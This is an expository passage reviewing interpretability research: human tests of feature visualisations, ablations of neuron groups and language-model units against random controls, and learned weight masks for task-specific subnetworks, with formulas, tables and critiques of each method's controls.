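The basic experiment comes from *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020). Participants saw reference images that strongly excited one channel of an image classifier, and usually also images that excited it very little. They then chose which of two new photographs would excite the channel more, so chance was 50%. In the main comparison, ten participants were right 82% of the time when the references were feature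 visualisations, which are images optimised for the channel. With real photographs as references, which the researchers had intended as a simple baseline, they were right 92% of the time and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Without references, participants were close to chance.

A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied the number and kind of reference images. With a single strongly exciting image, accuracy was 65% if the image was optimised and 73% if it was a photograph. Experts did no better than lay people. The 65% is more relevant to modules than the 82%, because Hod and colleagues also make one image per group. But the optimised images each showed a single channel, and they came from a more refined method than optimising plain pixels without a penalty. An image for a whole group has to be a compromise between many neurons, so it may well be less informative.

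In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks. Photographs helped more than optimised images in every network for which the study included both, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

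The standard task uses the two photographs in the dataset that excite the unit most and least. When the researchers made the task slightly harder by choosing less extreme photographs, accuracy with optimised images fell close to chance. People had been able to use the images to recognise extreme cases, but had learned little from them about how the unit usually behaves. Units that were easy in the standard task were not necessarily easy in the harder one.

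The images themselves can also be misleading. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose visualisations have nothing to do with their normal behaviour. In one case, they added a detector that could tell photographs from artificial images, so that a unit responded to feathers in photographs but produced a doughnut under feature visualisation. Doing this to every unit in the last layer lowered the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another method, they gave all 512 units of a layer nearly identical visualisations without changing the network's accuracy.

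The researchers had deliberately rigged those networks, but they found a related problem in ordinary ones. Ordinary networks process optimised images along largely different paths from photographs of the same class. Optimised images also usually cause much larger activations than any photograph does, and one of the tricks relies on this difference. The visualisation score therefore describes how a group behaves under conditions that may never occur in use. The comparison isn't unfair, since Hod and colleagues treat random groups the same way, but a module could score higher than its random groups on optimised images and be no more coherent on photographs.

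Newer methods make better images. *Magnitude-constrained optimisation*, or MACO, limits how the optimiser can alter the image so that it looks more natural. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment in which 174 participants predicted activations better with MACO than with the older method of Olah and colleagues. *VITAL* (2025) presents a method that aims for still more natural images and reports a test with 58 people, who rated how well an image fitted a given word, compared images for inner neurons with real photographs, and described images in their own words. VITAL's images were easier to understand than those of the older methods, including MACO. Both experiments were about visualising single units or classes, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between modules and random groups with either method.

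### The two-choice task has its own hidden advantage

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found that people can score above chance in the two-choice task without understanding the unit. They kept the images that activated a unit least but replaced those that activated it strongly with images from the middle of the ranking, 25,000th out of 50,000. These contain almost no information about what the unit responds to, so accuracy should have fallen to 50%. It was 60.0% for one network (2,480 trials) and 53.6% for another (1,840 trials).

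Their explanation is that participants work by elimination. If the least exciting images all show corn, a participant can reject a photograph of corn without knowing what the unit responds to. The size of this advantage differs between networks, which can change how they compare. Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83% for the first network and 80% for the second, but the second is ahead relative to these new baselines. A comparison of modules with random groups could go wrong in the same way if the least exciting images were more informative for one kind of group.

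Colin and colleagues replaced the task with two others. In the first, participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected a feature to respond. In the second, they described the feature in writing and rated their confidence. The features came from *sparse autoencoders*, which are auxiliary networks that express a layer's activations as combinations of a few directions at a time. For each feature, participants saw an optimised image, nine photographs and maps of where the feature responded, so the results don't isolate the value of the optimised images.

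The study covered six networks and analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people. On the clicking task, where 50 is chance, the networks' typical scores ranged from 71 to 86. People described DINOv2's features with the most confidence, but DINOv2 came last on the clicking task and on how similar different people's descriptions were. So asking people whether a module's image "makes sense" to them would be a poor test. The features that people understood best tended to respond in small, well-defined parts of the picture. The visualisation score doesn't capture this because it adds up activation over all positions.

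### Automatic labels for groups

A language model can label groups of neurons much faster than people can. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) groups neurons by what they respond to and, as the last step, uses a language model to label the groups.

NeurFlow explains one class at a time, such as "great white shark". It cuts images that the network assigns to this class into patches of different sizes and defines a neuron's concept as the 50 patches that excite it most. Starting from the output neuron for the class, it looks for the neurons in the layer below whose removal would most change which patches are in this top 50, normally keeping 16. Testing every combination would take too long, so it ranks the neurons by an estimate of their influence. It then repeats the procedure for each neuron it keeps.

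NeurFlow sorts each neuron's patches into sets of similar patches, then groups two neurons if a set from one resembles a set from the other. A neuron that responds to both fins and water can therefore share fins with some neurons and water with others, so the method handles mixed selectivity more naturally than one that puts every neuron in exactly one cluster. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read images, then describes what the patches of a group have in common.

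Cao and colleagues used random groups as a control only to test the effects of removing or keeping neurons. For 50 target neurons, they compared the chosen set with 100 random sets of equal size from the same layer. Removing the chosen set almost always changed the target's concept more. They also removed the neurons chosen for 50 classes. In one layer of GoogLeNet, this reduced accuracy almost to zero, while removing the same number of random neurons had a minimal effect.

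These results show that the chosen neurons matter for the class, but not that the groups are easier to understand than random ones, because Cao and colleagues didn't ask GPT-4o to label random groups. Even a random group might get a label such as "fin" or "grey skin", because all the patches for the shark class come from images that the network classified as sharks. Sorting the patches by similarity before labelling them also makes it easier to find something they have in common. A fair control would apply the same sorting and labelling to random groups of neurons, then test whether their labels predict responses to new images as well as the chosen groups' labels do.

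*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses a test that comes closer to such a control. It extracts features from a language model with crosscoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders, and sorts the features into clusters. GPT-4o is given automatically generated explanations of some of a cluster's features and has to pick another explanation from the same cluster out of five options, the other four of which come from other clusters. A randomly assembled cluster should give an accuracy of about 20%, so anything well above that means that the features have something in common. The test would also work for modules of neurons. But it depends on the quality of the explanations, and a language model finding a connection between features is not quite the same as a person understanding what the group does.

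### A blind comparison

The obvious experiment is to show people modules and random groups without telling them which is which. A search of arXiv, where most work in this field appears, found no such study, though the search would have missed one published only in a psychology journal.

*Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) reports the closest experiment to a comparison of modules with random groups. Participants saw a cluster of 24 photographs that all drove a channel to one extreme of its activation, either high or low. They had to match it to one of two other clusters, one from each extreme. The experiment covered several trained networks and, as a control, an untrained one. But it tested single channels instead of groups, and its control was a different network instead of a random group in the same network.

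A direct test could use one of the ImageNet networks, where the modules' advantage is consistent, and one of the CIFAR-10 networks, where it is largest. The researchers would pick modules at random, not by their scores, and draw a random group of the same size from the same layer for each. For every group, they would collect the photographs that activate it most, map where it responds in each one, and generate an optimised image. They should first divide each neuron's activation by its usual size, so that one very active neuron doesn't determine the photographs for the whole group.

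One set of participants would write a short description of what each group of neurons responds to. Other participants would see only a description and two new photographs, and choose the photograph that excites the group more. Because nobody sees weakly exciting examples, the elimination strategy that Colin and colleagues discovered wouldn't work. To measure how well participants can guess in other ways, the researchers could attach some descriptions to the wrong groups. The new photographs should not all be extreme cases, because Zimmermann and colleagues found that accuracy dropped quickly when the task became harder.

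An experiment that compares modules with random groups has to keep vague descriptions in its data, because "I don't know" is a result, and discarding it would hide the difference that the experiment is meant to detect. In a small study of two sparse-autoencoder features, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) discarded participants' answers when both explanations were missing or as vague as "I don't know". That may be sensible when the aim is to collect good descriptions.

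The cost would be manageable. Suppose that people choose correctly 60% of the time for random groups and 65% for modules. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% level, the number of answers needed for each kind of group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470

or 2,940 in total. Colin and colleagues analysed about 36 responses per person and paid each participant $2.95. At that rate, the choosing stage would take about 80 people and less than $250. The formula treats all answers as independent, which they aren't, since each person and each group contributes many of them. The real number might be several times higher, but that is still small beside the 130,000 responses that Zimmermann and colleagues collected. Efficient designs can lower the cost further. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports reducing the estimated cost of a large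 human evaluation of neuron explanations from $108,000 to $720.

A cheaper pilot study could replace human participants with an automatic estimator. *Mechanistic Interpretability*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes one that predicts how well people will understand a unit from the images that activate it most and least. Researchers could apply it to both modules and random groups. But it imitates the two-choice task, so it presumably has the same elimination problem, and its accuracy on groups is unknown.

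The experiment could also test the visualisation score by checking whether people do better on groups with higher scores. Random groups are as useful as modules for this purpose. If high-scoring random groups were as easy to understand as high-scoring modules, the score would be a good way to choose what to study, but the clustering would have added little beyond more high-scoring groups.

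## Removing a group and measuring the damage

Feature visualisation shows what activates a group of neurons, but not whether the rest of the network relies on it. Ablation tests this directly. Hod and colleagues removed their modules one at a time, did the same with 19 random groups per module, and measured the damage in two ways.

### Total damage and damage by class

To remove a group, they set all the weights into and out of its neurons to zero. They then ran the network on test images that had played no part in building the activation graph. Importance is the fall in accuracy. The other measure, the *class range*, compares the classes with one another. If Δᵢ is the fall in accuracy on class i, the class range is

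maxᵢ Δᵢ − minᵢ Δᵢ

which is the gap between the worst-hit and the least-hit class.

Suppose a network sorts pictures into ten equally common classes. Removing module A lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points in every class, while removing module B lowers it by 50 points on horses and doesn't change it on the other nine classes. Overall accuracy falls by 5 points either way, but the class range is 0 for A and 50 for B. Hod and colleagues treat a high class range as a sign of coherence, because a module like B seems to serve a particular class.

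An asterisk again marks a significant Fisher statistic. Chance gives a Fisher statistic of 0.98 and an effect of 1.

| Network and data | Grouping | Accuracy: Fisher | Accuracy: effect | Class range: Fisher | Class range: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | weights, whole network | 2.13* | 1.123 | 0.91 | 0.701 |
| | weights, by layer | 2.05* | 1.061 | 0.91 | 0.676 |
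| | activations, whole network | 1.46* | 0.883 | 1.00 | 0.646 |
| | activations, by layer | 1.69* | 0.929 | 1.03 | 0.687 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | weights, whole network | 1.29* | 0.837 | 0.84 | 0.527 |
| | weights, by layer | 1.10 | 0.814 | 0.94 | 0.635 |
| | activations, whole network | 1.73* | 1.078 | 0.70 | 0.543 |
| | activations, by layer | 1.46* | 0.939 | 0.92 | 0.625 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | weights, whole network | 1.50* | 0.682 | 2.12* | 0.407 |
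| | weights, by layer | 1.15* | 0.808 | 1.27* | 0.692 |
| | activations, whole network | 1.40* | 0.926 | 0.97 | 0.679 |
| | activations, by layer | 1.56* | 0.956 | 1.03 | 0.695 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | weights, whole network | 2.54* | 1.205 | 0.49 | 0.790 |
| | weights, by layer | 2.15* | 1.168 | 0.56 | 0.825 |
| | activations, whole network | 1.89* | 1.129 | 0.63 | 0.859 |
| | activations, by layer | 1.66* | 1.063 | 0.70 | 0.876 |
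| ResNet18, ImageNet | weights, whole network | 1.42* | 0.926 | 1.13 | 0.957 |
| | weights, by layer | 1.29* | 0.971 | 0.99 | 0.971 |
| | activations, whole network | 1.30* | 0.979 | 0.92 | 0.977 |
| | activations, by layer | 1.31* | 0.983 | 0.96 | 0.967 |

Nineteen of the twenty Fisher statistics for accuracy are significant, so the clustering nearly always finds more highly important groups than chance would explain. But only seven of the twenty effect measures are above 1, and four of those are for VGG-16. In VGG-16, removing a module from the network-wide weight clustering does about 50% more damage than removing a random group. In ResNet18, the same clustering method gives a Fisher statistic of 1.42 and an effect of 0.926. Some of its modules are unusually important, but removing a module does slightly less damage on average than removing a random group, though the difference is within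 two standard errors.

The effect measure can exaggerate small differences here. It gives the same value when removing a module does 0.01 points of damage and removing random groups does 0.02 as it does when the figures are 10 and 20. If removing most groups in a network does almost no damage, many of the values in the average reflect differences too small to matter.

For CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout or a penalty on large weights, Hod and colleagues report accuracy effects between 0.994 and 1.049, much closer to 1 than most of those in the table. However, the paper also gives the same sixteen figures as visualisation results for these networks, so at least one of the two sets must be wrong. The figures' standard errors are about as small as those of the other visualisation scores, which suggests that the mistake is in the ablation results.

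### What even damage rules out

Removing a module that recognised fire engines should harm accuracy on that class far more than on any other. In VGG-16, removing modules found by network-wide weight clustering does more total damage than removing random groups, but the class range is about 35% lower. This is good evidence that these modules don't specialise in single classes. Noise doesn't explain the lower range. The usual ImageNet validation set has only 50 pictures for each of its 1,000 classes, so one picture changes a class's accuracy by two points. But this noise affects modules and random groups alike, and should pull the effect measure towards 1.

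A module can be interpretable even if removing it harms all classes equally, because it may detect a feature that many classes share. Nearly every class depends on edges and contrasts, for example, so a group that detects them might have a class range of zero.

A low class range is consistent with modules of this kind but doesn't show that they exist, because damage would also be even if a removal disrupted the whole network. Many of the shared features that people find easy to name are not shared by all classes. Removing a fur detector should hurt performance on dogs and bears but not on trucks, which gives a high class range, just as removing a dog detector would. A low range therefore fits very general features or general disruption better than a feature like fur. To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher would have to look at the whole pattern of damage and check whether the worst-hit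 classes have something in common.

The main exception is the weight-based clustering of whole CIFAR-10 networks. Its Fisher statistic for class range is 2.12, but its effect measure of 0.407 corresponds to about a quarter of the random average. Removing a module from a minority of the clusters reduces performance on some classes much more than on others, while removing many of the other modules affects all classes almost equally. Results are similar with 8 clusters (1.94 and 0.270) and with 12 (2.01 and 0.388).

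### Important without being intelligible

Hod and colleagues base their measure on an ideal modular network, in which every sub-task is necessary and is carried out by a single group that does nothing else. Removing any group from such a network would do harm. But harm from removing a group doesn't prove that the group has its own sub-task, as the half of the fruit network that works on scattered pixels showed. A group can even be essential to the network without processing the picture at all.

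Suppose a neuron outputs 8 for every image. A neuron in the next layer multiplies this by a weight of 0.5 and adds a constant of −4, so the two contributions cancel out. The first neuron carries no information about the image. But if we set its output to zero, the total in the next neuron falls by 4 on every image, and the ReLU turns every total that used to be below 4 into zero. Zeroing a few such neurons could ruin the network's accuracy. *Mean ablation* avoids this by replacing an activation with its average, which is 8 here, so nothing changes. Hod and colleagues removed neurons only by setting their activations to zero.

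A group can also be intelligible without being important. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a language model in which people can tell what some single units do. One unit separates function words, such as "the", from content words. Removing its contribution changed the model's next-word prediction error by less than 0.001 nats (a logarithmic unit), which is negligible. The paper attributes this to training, which spreads each feature redundantly over many units.

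Averaging over all inputs can also hide a group's importance. *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020) reports an early example from an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. Removing ten "integrator" units from a layer of 650 did less damage overall than removing ten random units, but more damage on the last word of a sentence.

### Language units in language models

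Clustering groups units without reference to any task, and the researcher then has to work out what the groups do. In most ablation studies of language models, the researcher instead starts with a function, such as grammar, and looks for the units that seem to serve it. A successful test shows that the function depends on those units more than on others, but not that a method that makes no use of grammar would have found them.

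Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas with a *localiser*, which compares activity during sentences with activity during strings of made-up words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied this method to language models, using 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve made-up words. A transformer, the standard design for language models, is a stack of blocks that each pass a long list of numbers to the next. The study treats each position in each block's list as a unit, so an eight-billion-parameter LLaMA model, with 32 blocks and 4,096 positions per block, has 131,072 units. The researchers used a t-test to measure how much more strongly each unit responded to sentences than to made-up words, and chose the highest-ranking units as the model's language units.

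They then set between 0.125% and 1% of the units to zero in ten models and tested them on three collections of language tasks. As a control, they removed the same number of units at random from the rest of the model, three times per model. Even at 0.125%, which is 164 units in the LLaMA model, removing language units had a large effect, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages, in standard deviations) of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for random units. Mistral-7B still continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog" after losing 1% of its units at random, but repeated the word "fool" after losing its language units.

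The difference is large, but the control is looser than the one for image classifiers. AlKhamissi and colleagues drew random units from the whole model, not from the same layers as the language units, so part of the gap could come from differences between layers. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle raise a more serious objection. They argue that the localiser may have picked out outlier neurons, and that removing these would explain the damage even if there were no language network. Language models tend to have a few units with activations far larger than the rest. Zeroing one of them can disturb the model whatever its function, for the same reason as with the neuron that always outputs 8. Comparing against random groups does little to rule this out, because they rarely include such a unit. If a model had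 five, a random 0.125% of its units would include one of them less than 1% of the time.

Later studies of grammar found similar gaps. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) looked for the units most responsive to each of 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. Removing the top 1% lowered accuracy by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for a random 1%. The gap also appeared when they removed 0.5% or 5% of the units. They repeated the test with mean ablation, which makes outliers a less likely explanation.

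*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) used better-matched random groups. It identified 5,228 neurons related to grammatical categories, about 1.1% of all neurons in a 32-layer model, and compared them with random neurons, matching the number in each layer. Switching off the chosen neurons changed the grammatical category of the predicted next word in 41.2% of cases on average, against about 3.6% for the random ones. Differences between layers can't explain this gap. These figures aren't comparable with a fall in accuracy, because a prediction can change category without becoming wrong.

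By contrast, *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) found that removing grammar-related units from the hidden states, the numbers that pass between blocks, did practically the same damage as removing random ones. Removing random hidden-state units did considerable harm, whereas removing random units inside the blocks lowered accuracy by less than 1%. AlKhamissi and colleagues also removed random units from between the blocks, but this did very little damage. The damage from removing a random group depends on the model and on where the units come from, so researchers have to measure it each time.

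### Less success with reasoning

The localiser works much less well outside language. AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for units that serve demanding reasoning and units that serve *theory of mind*, the ability to infer what other people think. Removing the reasoning units did more damage than removing random units in only three of the ten models, and removing the theory of mind units did so in four.

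Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, testing 11 language models and 5 models that also read images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. Their reasoning localiser compared responses to hard and easy arithmetic. Their theory-of-mind localiser compared responses to ten stories about a person with a false belief and ten about a photograph that no longer matched reality. They removed the 1% of units with the highest activation. As controls, they separately removed the 1% with the lowest activation and random units drawn 15 times per model.

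Removing the high-activation units did no more damage than removing either control group on any of the six benchmarks. On a set of mathematics problems, removing the low-activation units did significantly more damage. Removing the arithmetic units harmed performance on theory-of-mind tasks more than removing the theory-of-mind units did.

This result suggests that a label can be easy to understand but misleading. The localiser identified "theory-of-mind units", but the model's performance on theory-of-mind tasks depended on them no more than on random units. The result is weaker evidence that no theory-of-mind units exist. The localiser used only ten stories of each kind, and Jamaa and colleagues themselves suggest larger and more varied sets of examples. They also looked only at the output of each block, so they could have missed specialised neurons inside the blocks.

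### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han, Andreas and colleagues (*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, August 2026) looked inside the blocks and chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer instead of their activity. They used six models with between 24 and 123 billion parameters, and 46 tasks from four domains that neuroscientists associate with different brain networks: eight tasks about language, twenty about formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine about the physical world and nine about social situations.

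Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every neuron, *attribution patching* computes

(z − z′) × g

where z is the neuron's activation on the original question, z′ is its activation on the altered one, and g is how fast the model's preference for the right answer rises with that activation. If z is 3, z′ is 1 and g is 0.2, the score is 0.4, an estimate of how much preference the model would lose if the neuron behaved as it does on the altered question. A neuron has to detect the difference and also influence the answer to score well. For each task, Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1%, which is 1,311 neurons in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest.

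Overlap is the number of neurons two tasks share divided by the number in either set. It averaged 12.9% for tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for tasks from different domains. For two sets of 1,311 neurons, that is about 300 shared neurons and about 76. Two random sets of that size would share only one or two, so even tasks from different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance. The gap between same-domain and different-domain tasks is smaller when the sets include more neurons. With the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap is 14.1% within a domain and 10.2% across domains.

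Tasks from one domain tend to use similar words, which might explain the overlap without any specialisation. To check this, Han and colleagues sorted the tasks into four clusters, using either neuron overlap or the similarity of the questions' text. They then scored how well the clusters matched the four domains, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The clusters based on neuron overlap scored 0.78. Those based on text similarity scored 0.12 for shared vocabulary, 0.36 for word meanings, 0.39 for sentence meanings, and 0.04 for the vectors that one of the models assigns to words before any processing. Belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after they controlled for each kind of text similarity, though least strongly after controlling for sentence meaning.

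These checks make wording unlikely to explain the whole result. They do less to rule out format as an explanation, since seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples. Han and colleagues also ran the analysis on GPT-2, a far smaller model that fails the reasoning tasks, and the analysis separated only language from the rest. They take this as evidence that the structure doesn't come from the tasks themselves. But GPT-2 also differs from the other models in size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ability.

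The ablation test replaced the activations of the top neurons for one task with those that belong to the wrong answer on another task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they didn't. Language neurons were the most selective. Altering them lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point elsewhere. For social reasoning neurons, the falls were 7.9 and 2.0 points, and the difference was not significant.

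The size of these falls depends heavily on the method, because the replacement activations push the model towards the wrong answer. In one of the six models, Han and colleagues also tried replacing the activations with zeros and with averages. The fall within formal reasoning was then 6.2 points with zeros and 8.0 with averages, compared with 32.9 with the misleading activations. In all four domains, the damage was still larger within the domain than across domains, so the selectivity doesn't depend on which replacement is used.

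Han and colleagues don't report removing random groups of equal size. As a control, they remove the same number of top neurons from other domains. This is stricter than a random group in one respect. Those neurons are also important for something, so the result can't simply mean that removing influential neurons does harm. The control also tests whether the damage is specific to a domain, which random groups alone can't do. But it doesn't show how much damage an arbitrary group would cause. Removing 19 random groups, each with as many neurons in each layer as the chosen group, would measure this. The comparison would be most informative for social reasoning, where removing the chosen neurons did not clearly cause more damage than removing those from other domains.

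## Learning a mask for each task

Csordás and colleagues reverse the order of most ablation studies by choosing a task first and then training a mask to find the weights needed for it, so every module comes with a label. However, training a mask can produce good performance even on untrained weights. A random set of weights is therefore a much weaker control here than for modules found by clustering.

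### How to train a mask

Csordás and colleagues first train the network on its full task, such as adding and multiplying, and freeze its weights. They then choose a target task, such as addition alone. Each weight wᵢ gets a new number, its logit lᵢ, which sets the probability of keeping the weight:

σ(lᵢ) = 1/(1 + e^(−lᵢ))

Every logit starts at about 2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9. From here on, training changes only the logits.

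A mask that could multiply weights by any number might rescale them and so change what the network computes. The method therefore allows only two options for each weight, keep or remove. At each training step, it draws two random numbers between 0 and 1, U₁ and U₂, for every weight and computes

sᵢ = σ((lᵢ − ln(ln U₁ / ln U₂)) / τ)

This formula is the Gumbel-sigmoid, and τ is a temperature, which the researchers set to 1. The network keeps the weight for this step if sᵢ is above 0.5. If the logit is 2.2, draws of 0.5 and 0.2 give sᵢ = 0.95, so the weight is kept, while draws of 0.01 and 0.9 give sᵢ = 0.17, so it is removed. The probability of keeping the weight is exactly σ(lᵢ), which is 90% here.

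A jump from 0 to 1 has no useful slope, so gradient descent can't work with it directly. The *straight-through* trick gets around this by writing the choice as

bᵢ = [1(sᵢ > 0.5) − sᵢ]ₛₜₒₚ + sᵢ

where 1(sᵢ > 0.5) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. When the software computes the network's output, the two sᵢ terms cancel, and bᵢ is exactly 0 or 1. When it computes the gradient, it treats the bracket as a constant, so bᵢ appears to change smoothly with sᵢ. The network runs with wᵢbᵢ in place of each weight.

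Nothing so far favours a small mask. Csordás and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the target task's loss:

α Σᵢ lᵢ

The penalty pushes all logits down at the same rate, so a logit stays high only if removing its weight would increase the task loss. After training, the mask keeps every weight whose probability is above 0.5. Most probabilities end up close to 0 or 1.

The choice of α affects the conclusions. If α is too low, the masks keep unnecessary weights and seem to share more than they do, and if it is too high, they lose essential weights. The researchers set α by training a mask on the full task. They raise α until performance begins to drop, then lower it until the masked network performs adequately again, for example at more than 95% of its original level.

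The masks cover weights because two functions can share neurons but use different weights. The researchers give the example of an LSTM, whose internal gates control what the network remembers. The current input and the network's previous state can both operate the same gate, but through different weights. A mask over neurons couldn't separate these two uses.

### Specialisation without reuse

Csordás and colleagues test whether networks *specialise*, using different modules for very different functions, and whether they *reuse* modules, using the same module wherever a function recurs. For example, a network that computes a × b and (c + d) × e could use one multiplier for both products, and that multiplier would then learn from examples of both expressions.

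They measure specialisation on a network that adds or multiplies two numbers below 100 and gives the last two digits of the answer. Both operations use the same input and output neurons, and an extra input indicates which one to perform. To measure reuse, they train a network to compute two separate sums, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each. Both sums require the same operation, so the network could reuse one adder for both.

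In both experiments, a mask trained on one task gives 100% accuracy on that task and at most 3% on the other. Inverting the mask, which removes the module's weights and keeps all the others, is the more demanding test.

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on the same task | Accuracy on the other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | addition | 13% | 69% |
| Feedforward | multiplication | 17% | 20% |
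| LSTM | addition | 2% | 6% |
| LSTM | multiplication | 2% | 1% |
| Feedforward | first sum | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | second sum | 21% | 92% |
| LSTM, both sums at once | first sum | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM, both sums at once | second sum | 2% | 99% |
| LSTM, one sum at a time | first sum | 4% | 96% |
| LSTM, one sum at a time | second sum | 3% | 99% |

The two sums show an almost perfect double dissociation, even though they are the same function. Addition and multiplication, which are different functions, show none. Removing the addition weights from the feedforward network leaves much of its multiplication intact, but removing the multiplication weights ruins both operations. In the LSTM, removing either set ruins both. So neither the presence nor the absence of a double dissociation proves whether two modules do the same job.

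It isn't surprising that the two sums separate, because each has its own inputs and outputs, and removing those connections is bound to disable it. Csordás and colleagues therefore repeated the test, inverting the masks only in the hidden layers. These layers also contain largely separate adders. In the LSTM that received both sums at once, removing one sum's hidden weights left 16% accuracy on that sum and at least 97% on the other. In the feedforward network, the figures were about 8% and 62%.

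They also restored all the original input and output weights, including those no mask had kept, while leaving the inverted masks on the hidden layers. Accuracy was then around 90% on both sums, including the one whose hidden weights they had removed. The network seems to contain several subnetworks that can each perform the task. A mask therefore identifies weights that are sufficient for a task, but other weights may be sufficient too.

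The conclusion that networks fail to reuse modules depends on the method's ability to detect reuse. To check this, the researchers edited a trained network so that both sums entered and left the hidden layers through identical weights. The masks for the two sums then shared almost all their hidden weights, as expected.

Another experiment gave similar evidence against reuse. A network learned to classify handwritten digits under a series of different pixel shuffles. A new first layer could undo each shuffle, so the later layers could have stayed the same. But the network shared less than 20% of its weights between shuffles until it began to run out of free ones. Csordás and colleagues conclude from their results that modules tend not to be shared. They suggest this may be because ordinary weights are bad at moving information without altering it. A network with one adder would have to bring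 both pairs of numbers to it in the same format, which may be harder than learning a second adder.

### Commands and picture classes

SCAN is a set of artificial commands, such as "jump twice", that a network must translate into a sequence of actions. Networks trained on a restricted set of commands often fail on new combinations, and the usual explanation is a lack of examples. To rule this out, Csordás and colleagues first trained an LSTM and a transformer on the full range of commands, then trained masks on restricted sets. One set included "jump" by itself but left out every longer command containing it.

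The masked networks did much worse on the missing combinations, which they had handled before masking. In the LSTM, the mask removed almost half the weights leading to the "jump" output. The restricted set contained enough information to use every rule, so the researchers conclude that the networks had learned patterns for particular combinations instead of general rules. They found similar drops when they trained masks on easy mathematics problems and tested them on hard ones.

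The results show that some weights matter only for particular combinations. They are weaker evidence that the network has no general rule for "twice". The mask only has to handle "jump" by itself, and a short route through the network may be enough for that. The penalty would then remove the connections between "jump" and the rule for "twice", even if the rule were fully general.

For image classifiers, the researchers trained one mask on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and ten more with one class left out each time. They kept the final layer's mask fixed so that the omitted class would not simply lose its output. In a small convolutional network, the omitted class lost 40% to 60% of its accuracy. In ResNet-110, a much deeper network, it lost close to 100%. The other classes lost little accuracy. Without the aeroplane weights, the small network misclassified aeroplanes as birds or ships, which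 also tend to appear against a blue background.

This result can be reconciled with the ablation results of Hod and colleagues, in which removing a module mostly affected all classes more evenly than removing a random group did. These masks come from a search for weights that serve one class, while clustering uses no information about classes. A network can contain many weights that serve one class without having any cluster devoted to a class.

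The search may also exaggerate the specialisation. When a mask is trained without aeroplanes, "aeroplane" is never the right answer, so training favours removing weights that raise its probability, including weights that are useful elsewhere but not essential. Some of the damage may therefore come from training the mask to avoid an answer, rather than from removing a pre-existing aeroplane module.

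### Overlap depends on size

Csordás and colleagues also measure how many weights two masks share. *Intersection over union*, or IoU, is the number of weights the masks share divided by the number in at least one of them. *Intersection over minimum* is the number of shared weights divided by the number in the smaller mask, so it is 1 if the smaller mask lies inside the larger one.

Both measures depend on size. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, and the researchers acknowledge that this partly explains the low IoU between the two. Suppose that one mask keeps a fraction p of the weights and the other keeps a larger fraction q. If the masks are unrelated, they share a fraction pq, so

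IoU by chance = pq/(p + q − pq)

while the highest possible IoU is p/q. To illustrate, let the addition mask keep 10% of the weights and the multiplication mask 38%:

| | IoU | Intersection over minimum |
|---|---|---|
| No shared weights | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated masks | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Smaller mask entirely inside the larger | 0.26 | 1 |

An IoU of 0.15 between these masks would mean that 63% of the addition weights also served multiplication, compared with 38% by chance, even though such a low score looks like near-complete separation. Intersection over minimum can reach 1 even when the masks differ in size, but its chance value equals the density of the larger mask, so a large mask seems to share many weights with any other mask.

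An observed overlap between two masks is therefore meaningful only when compared with the overlap expected by chance and the maximum possible overlap. Both should be calculated separately for each layer, because two unrelated masks that are dense in the same layers and sparse in the others will overlap more across the whole network than their total sizes suggest.

The same caution applies to tests of whether mask training gives consistent results. Csordás and colleagues trained two masks for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes and found a mean IoU of 93%. If two unrelated masks each keep a fraction p of the weights, their IoU by chance is p/(2 − p), which is 0.05 if they keep 10% of the weights and 0.82 if they keep 90%. Chance would produce 93% only if the masks kept about 96% of the weights. The researchers chose pairs of classes to make the masks sparse, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.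 The search is therefore stable, but it could still build the same new solution each time.

### Good masks on random weights

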